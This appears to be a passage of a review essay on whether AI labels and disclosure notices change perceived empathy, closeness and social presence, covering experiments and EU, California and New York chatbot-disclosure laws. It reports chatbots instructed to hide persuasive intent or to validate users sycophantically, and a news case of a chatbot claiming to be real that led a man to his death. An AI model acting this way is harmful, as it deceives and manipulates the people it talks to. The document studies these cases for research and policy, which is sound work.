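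Perceived empathy can fall without any change in social presence. Someone who learns that a machine wrote a friend's postcard would value it less, even though the card had never given her a sense of company. The drop in perceived empathy that Rubin and colleagues report is therefore poor evidence that an AI label weakens presence, and its size is not a sound estimate of that effect.

Two findings still suggest that presence falls to some extent. People in Rubin and colleagues' studies reported a difference in their own emotions, which is harder to explain as an opinion about what the partner is. Raveendhran and Foulk's participants worried less about being judged when they thought an AI was helping them. In one experiment, 600 people imagined being late for work, listened to a supervisor berate them, and then heard the same recorded words of comfort, attributed to either a coworker or an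 AI. Fear of making a bad impression averaged 3.45 out of 5 with the coworker and 3.00 with the AI (*d* = 0.44). If worrying about what someone thinks of you requires some feeling that someone is there, then the AI label reduced that part of social presence, and participants were less anxious and stressed as a result.

On present evidence, the best explanation for the lower empathy ratings of replies labelled as AI is that people value care from a person, though lower effort and dislike of AI probably contribute. The explanation for lower closeness is less certain, because most of the gap Kleinert and colleagues found existed before the partner had said anything caring or confiding. Expectations about AI seem the most likely source of that early part of the gap.

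Researchers could separate care from humanness by adding a third label. One group would believe that a person had just written the reply to them, another that an AI had, and a third that a person had written it last year for anyone with a similar problem. The third label keeps the human author but removes any attention to the particular reader. If people rated the reply as low under this label as under the AI label, the low ratings would reflect the lack of someone's attention rather than the lack of a human author. Adding questions about social presence would show whether it falls along with perceived empathy or stays the same.

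### When a machine describes a life

The label experiments may also contain a mismatch between the content of the replies and the AI label, which ordinary chatbots can avoid. In Kleinert and colleagues' study, PaLM 2 answered as a 25-year-old student with a home, friends and treasured memories. Such details are touching when readers think a person wrote them, but readers who are told an AI did can tell they are invented. This mismatch could account for part of the 0.45-point drop, and that part might disappear if the AI spoke as an AI.

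In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song varied what an AI claimed about itself while always presenting it as an AI. They had 193 Korean students complete a short counselling session with a chatbot called Cure, which appeared either as a photograph of a woman or as a faceless device. In one version, Cure gave only facts. In a second, it described a painful experience that somebody had told it about during its counselling work, and in a third, it described the same experience as its own. Cure's lines were fixed, and students answered by clicking buttons with prewritten replies.

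Cure's appearance changed the effect of what it said. With the device, intimacy averaged 3.25 out of 7 when Cure gave facts, 4.21 when it retold someone else's experience, and 3.45 when it claimed the experience as its own. With the woman's photograph, the averages for the same three kinds of reply were 2.90, 3.35 and 4.11. Students did not find the personal claims inappropriate in either case. Jang and colleagues think that a machine's claim that it has suffered contradicts what people believe about machines, and that a human face makes the contradiction less obvious.

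Social presence showed a similar but weaker pattern. With the device, it was highest when Cure retold someone else's experience. With the photograph, both kinds of story produced more presence than facts alone. Jang and colleagues call this result tentative because the interaction was smaller than the smallest one their sample could reliably detect. They also removed 21 suspicious responses, all from the group that saw the device and heard the retold story. The removal may have been justified, but it means that the device's highest average is based on 31 people.

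All the students knew that Cure was an AI, so disclosure cannot explain the differences between versions. These differences suggest that the same label can fit a chatbot better or worse, depending on how it looks and what it says about itself. Jang and colleagues did not test a chatbot without a picture, so it is unclear which pattern a text-only chatbot would follow. Kleinert and colleagues' procedure could help answer that. Under the AI label, half of the participants would read a fictional student's answers, as in the original study, and the other half would read answers in which the model presented itself as an AI, for instance by describing a memory that users often share with it. If closeness were higher in the second group, some of the drop in closeness attributed to disclosure would be due to the AI pretending to have a past.

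## AI notices shown to people who already know

People who deliberately open ChatGPT already know it is an AI, so an AI notice mainly makes that fact more salient while they chat. It gives them little information, unlike a label that tells people whether they are talking to a human or an AI.

Drawing attention to the machine might still matter, since presence theorists hold that conscious awareness of the technology can break presence. Two large experiments from the summer of 2026 tested AI notices in live conversations with language models.

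### A persuasive chatbot with and without a notice

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot argued for a policy with facts and evidence, and had been instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. All participants were told that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

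About a third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The rest saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its aim. The chatbot had no information about which card a participant had seen, so it could not adapt.

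Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 with the AI notice. It rose by only 6.3 when participants also learned what the chatbot was trying to do.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set equivalence bounds for persuasion in advance, at 3.7 points in either direction. Under those bounds, the notice could have removed almost 30% of the chatbot's influence and still counted as making no practical difference. The 90% interval for the notice's effect was narrower, from −1.97 to 2.08 points, which rules out a reduction in the chatbot's influence of more than about a sixth.

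The bounds for warmth were 5.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants who saw the notice rated the chatbot 1.35 points warmer, with a 90% interval from −0.96 to 3.65. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 22 points, so the bounds correspond to a *d* of roughly 0.23. A drop of a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, as in many of the label experiments, would be about 5.5 to 7.5 points. Warmth is not the same measure as empathy or closeness, but the interval excludes a drop of that size, and even a drop of one point.

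However, the bounds for a negligible difference were wide. Participants who learned of the chatbot's intent rated it 5.02 points colder than those who saw only the AI notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr rightly treat this as a real effect, but the estimate is slightly smaller than the largest difference they had decided in advance to count as negligible.

The AI notice probably had so little effect because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. Asked afterwards whom they had talked to, 98 to 99% of participants in every group said an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the group without a notice falsely remembered seeing an AI label. Some people in that group may have worked out what they were talking to from its polished replies, in which case people who saw the notice learned this only a minute or two earlier. Inattention doesn't explain the small effect, because 97.8% of the people who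 saw only the AI notice remembered it.

Given these figures, a notice can have little effect by informing people. If learning that they are talking to a machine lowers people's warmth by 0.3 standard deviations, and a notice informs the 2% who would otherwise be mistaken, average warmth would fall by 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 400,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Any effect detectable in an ordinary experiment would therefore have to come from salience.

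Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not measure social presence, and neither persuasion nor warmth is a good substitute for it. A sound argument can change someone's mind without making them feel they are in someone's company. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which a dialogue was about as persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Warmth is a closer substitute, but a person can seem cold and still feel very present. The colder ratings after the intent disclosure may mean only that people dislike a partner with a hidden motive.

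Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, offer a less direct comparison. They placed a bot called Alex in groups of four or five people debating the use of AI in healthcare, where it introduced arguments that nobody had raised. Adding "AI" to its name made no significant difference to how many arguments participants went on to use. The label may have been new information to some participants, who might otherwise have taken Alex for a person. However, the researchers measured what participants argued, not whether Alex felt like one of the group.

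### Warnings about a chatbot that flatters

A notice might matter more when the conversation is personal. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people each send eight messages to a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had made the model sycophantic by instructing it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Someone who had left a friend out of a party, for example, would be told that this made sense in the circumstances.

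One group chatted without a banner. A second group saw a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group read that the chatbot was AI and might validate them even when they were wrong. The fourth group read the same warning with an added sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being. The banners stayed on the screen throughout the chat.

The basic AI notice did not significantly change any of the participants' perceptions of the chatbot, and every difference was below 0.08 standard deviations. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 90% intervals extend roughly 0.09 either side of each estimate. All of these results would therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2, but some might fail at 0.15, the smallest effect Ibrahim and colleagues had decided to treat as meaningful.

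People who read either of the two stronger warnings did trust the chatbot's morals less than people who saw no banner (*d* of −0.18 and −0.16). They also thought it less objective (−0.11 for both) and were less inclined to use it again (−0.15 and −0.11). But neither warning significantly reduced what Ibrahim and colleagues call perceived responsiveness, which covers feeling understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for.

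The items came from Yin and colleagues, who had found that people felt less heard when they thought a message came from an AI. Scores on similar measures fell when researchers changed what people believed about the author, and held steady when a banner repeated what people presumably already knew. The two experiments differed in other ways, but we would expect these results if believing that the author is an AI matters more than being reminded of it.

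Responsiveness is also closer to social presence than persuasion is, but it doesn't measure whether anyone seemed to be there. An average of six items can hide a change in one. The label experiments give reason to expect a drop in the rating for "cared for". If that rating fell by half a point on the seven-point scale and the other five stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.08 points, which this experiment could easily miss.

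Ibrahim and colleagues also asked whether participants thought they had been in the right, and whether they intended to apologise or repair the conflict. No banner changed these answers significantly. The researchers suggest that warnings affect people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery may work through feelings that the warnings don't change. They cite earlier research on people in which flattery still influenced those who recognised it as insincere. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it doesn't easily explain the result for apologies, since deciding whether to apologise to a friend is also a considered judgement.

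A simpler reading is that people changed their minds on the points the warnings raised. The stronger banners were about bias, and participants became more doubtful about the chatbot's objectivity and morals. No banner mentioned whether a chatbot can understand or care about anyone, and participants still felt about as understood and cared for as before.

### Users whose attachment includes the knowledge

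Both experiments recruited people for one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Lawmakers worry more about users with an established AI companion, many of whom already know it is a machine. Rob, for example, is an engineer who wrote the platform that runs his AI girlfriend, so he would learn nothing from an AI notice.

Some users like chatbots partly because there is no person on the other end. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions about turning to language models in distress. People valued being anonymous, not being judged, and owing nothing in return. *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps*, an earlier study of app reviews, quotes a user who was glad of an AI because it meant "not overburdening my friends or family". *Tool or Companion?* cites research from several countries in which people who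 were more attached to chatbots also reported less loneliness and more emotional support, privacy and freedom from judgement.

This evidence doesn't establish what causes the attachment. Huang and colleagues point out that people who post on Reddit may not resemble other users, and someone who is already fond of a chatbot may think of good reasons for it later. But the evidence does show that knowing a chatbot is a machine and feeling attached to it can coexist and support each other.

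This is a difficulty for the illusion of nonmediation. A woman who tells a chatbot about her drinking because it can't gossip is thinking of it as a machine when she is most open with it. Under the theory, some other part of her perception may still overlook the technology, but her openness isn't evidence that it does.

### Whether reminders could backfire

In February 2026, public-health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper against relying on reminders that a chatbot isn't human. They argue that these reminders may not work on people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and may make some of them worse off. Their universities described the argument in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and in *Ask the expert*, Higley's (2026) interview with Campos-Castillo.

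Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite several studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots they knew were not human. So this knowledge doesn't prevent attachment, but it might still limit it. The same people could have become more attached to a partner they took for a person, and we can't tell whether they would have from studies of people who are already attached.

The claim that reminders do harm is mostly conjecture, although parts of it rest on research. In one version, a reminder keeps the user aware that the chatbot isn't human, so she worries less about being judged and reveals more, and revealing more deepens her attachment. Campos-Castillo refers to decades of research on how revealing more affects attachment. It is less certain that people reveal more when they think of the chatbot as a machine. Gratch and colleagues' experiment supports this, but the average across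 the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled does not.

None of this evidence shows that a reminder makes people confide more. A user who chose a chatbot because it won't judge her had that reassurance before any notice appeared. The argument that reminders encourage confiding also fits poorly with the claim that they fail because people already know they are talking to a machine. If users learn nothing new from a reminder, it can make them confide more only by drawing their attention to what they already know, which might just as easily weaken their relationship with the chatbot.

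The other version is that a reminder could make an isolated person feel lonelier. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo infer this from research into a "bittersweet paradox", in which users find comfort in a chatbot but are also sad that it is artificial. The research documents this sadness but doesn't show that notices add to it. The inference is still reasonable, since most people would rather not be reminded of a painful fact while seeking comfort. But a user who is sad about it all day may hardly register one more mention.

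Their most serious concern is that a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wishes to join the chatbot in its own reality. Campos-Castillo notes that a young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. This is a reason for caution with vulnerable users, but it is not evidence that a reminder prompted the wish. Two other teenagers had written of "shifting" to another reality, but Campos-Castillo says it is unclear whether such ideas led to risky chatbot use or whether both came from other distress.

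In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the basic notice did not make people feel noticeably more or less cared for, or more or less inclined to come back. That counts against a large average effect in either direction on a first meeting. We can learn little from it about lonely people with a long-standing companion, and the researchers did not measure sadness. The experiment also could not have ruled out rare harm. If a notice seriously upset one user in 1,000, a group of 650 would include no such user about half the time.

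### Who might need reminding

The same arithmetic supports the case for reminders. If 1 or 2% of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's 1,500 participants really did not know what they had been talking to, that is 15 to 30 people, though some of them probably just answered carelessly. The same share of ten million users would be 100,000 to 200,000 people, and a benefit to them would not show up in the average.

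Volunteers for online experiments are also unlikely to include the people most at risk. Luria (2025), in *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design*, recounts a Reuters report about a cognitively impaired man. A chatbot had told him that it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York City, and he died after a fall on his way there. He believed the chatbot was a person, which is the mistake a notice should correct, but a notice might not have worked because the chatbot itself was telling him the opposite.

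Researchers have given more general reasons to expect such cases. *Technological folie à deux* argues that people with existing mental-health conditions may face greater risks from chatbots, particularly if they are isolated or have trouble telling what is real. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a concern that people with mental-health problems may mistake a chatbot's manner for real empathy and expect too much of it. They could do so while knowing that the chatbot is a program, so a notice saying it is "not human" might not correct the mistake.

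Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders can be useful in some contexts and less risky when the conversation is less emotional, and they want research on when to send them. They disagree with lawmakers mainly about sending everyone the same message on a timer.

### What the laws require, and what they take for granted

The European rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, chatbot providers must design their chatbots so that users learn they are interacting with an AI system no later than their first interaction. The rule makes an exception where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

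The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, state that this exception should cover only cases with almost no doubt left, since people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. It covers a coding assistant open only to professional developers, but not a chatbot that, like ChatGPT, is open to the general public, including children and people with cognitive disabilities for whom the interaction is less obvious. Because the Commission wants the notice to reach the people who need it, most Europeans who see it will already know they are using AI.

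In its guidelines, the European Commission says that one prominent notice will usually be enough, and warns that people stop noticing banners that are always there. It thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for AI companions and for long conversations with people in distress. It also expects a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks or seems confused. Of these measures, the last comes closest to informing people when they don't know they are talking to a machine.

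By contrast, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires companies to notify adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the companion was human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is talking to an AI. It must also remind the minor, at least every three hours of continuing use, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An earlier version would have required reminders for every user, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, LexBlog reports.

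The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires companion services to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, regardless of their age or whether they think they are talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The opening notice is required at most once a day. The rule has been in force since 5 November 2025.

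The difference matters for someone like P4, who knows that chatbots have no empathy. If he opened a plainly labelled companion app in Los Angeles, the law might never require a notice. In New York, he would get one every day he used it. He could get only one notice there for six separate half-hour chats in a day, but he would get two during an unbroken chat of just over three hours.

Each rule rests on a different idea of what knowledge does to people:

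| Rule | Notice to an adult who already knows | Psychological assumption |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | One at the start, unless the AI is obvious | People who know it is an AI can judge better how far to trust it |
| EU guidelines on companions | Periodic reminders as well | Awareness fades in long or emotional use, and renewing it protects people |
| California | None, if a reasonable person would not be misled | The harm comes from a false belief |
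| New York | One at the start and one every three hours | Repeating a known fact, or interrupting the user, reduces harm |

The European assumption about trust may hold for people who learn from the notice that they are talking to an AI, but the evidence so far goes against it for people who already knew. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice made participants no harder to persuade and no more likely to feel manipulated, and Ibrahim and colleagues' basic notice did not lower trust. These results best fit California's assumption that a notice is useful to adults only when they mistake the AI for a person. Under that assumption, the notice rule does not help adults who are harmed by their attachment to an AI they know is a machine.

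Neither experiment tests New York's timed reminders, since nobody chatted for close to three hours. The state's announcement, carried in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use", which suggests that their wording may not be what matters. If the aim is to interrupt, "you have been chatting for three hours" might work as well as "you are not talking to a human", without the risk that worries Laestadius and Campos-Castillo. California has since moved further in this direction with time limits, which can work whatever a child believes about the chatbot. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the governor signed bills in September to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions.

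An earlier New York bill, according to the text from the New York State Senate, would have had companions announce that they were computer programs and "unable to feel human emotion". Campos-Castillo attributes this wording to the law in her interview with Higley, but the section in force requires only the statement that the user is not communicating with a human. The two messages could have quite different effects, because almost every user knows that a chatbot isn't human, but people disagree about whether it understands or feels anything. If people revise their opinions on the points a warning covers, as Ibrahim and colleagues' participants seem to have done, the dropped statement about emotion is more likely to make users feel less cared for, and also more likely to hurt them.

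Researchers could compare the messages among people who already use a companion chatbot. At the same point in a long session, one group would see only a suggestion to take a break, a second would read that the chatbot is not human, a third would read that it cannot feel, and a fourth would see no message. Researchers would ask about social presence and mood ten minutes later and again after a month. The comparison would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the interruption and show whether either lasts.
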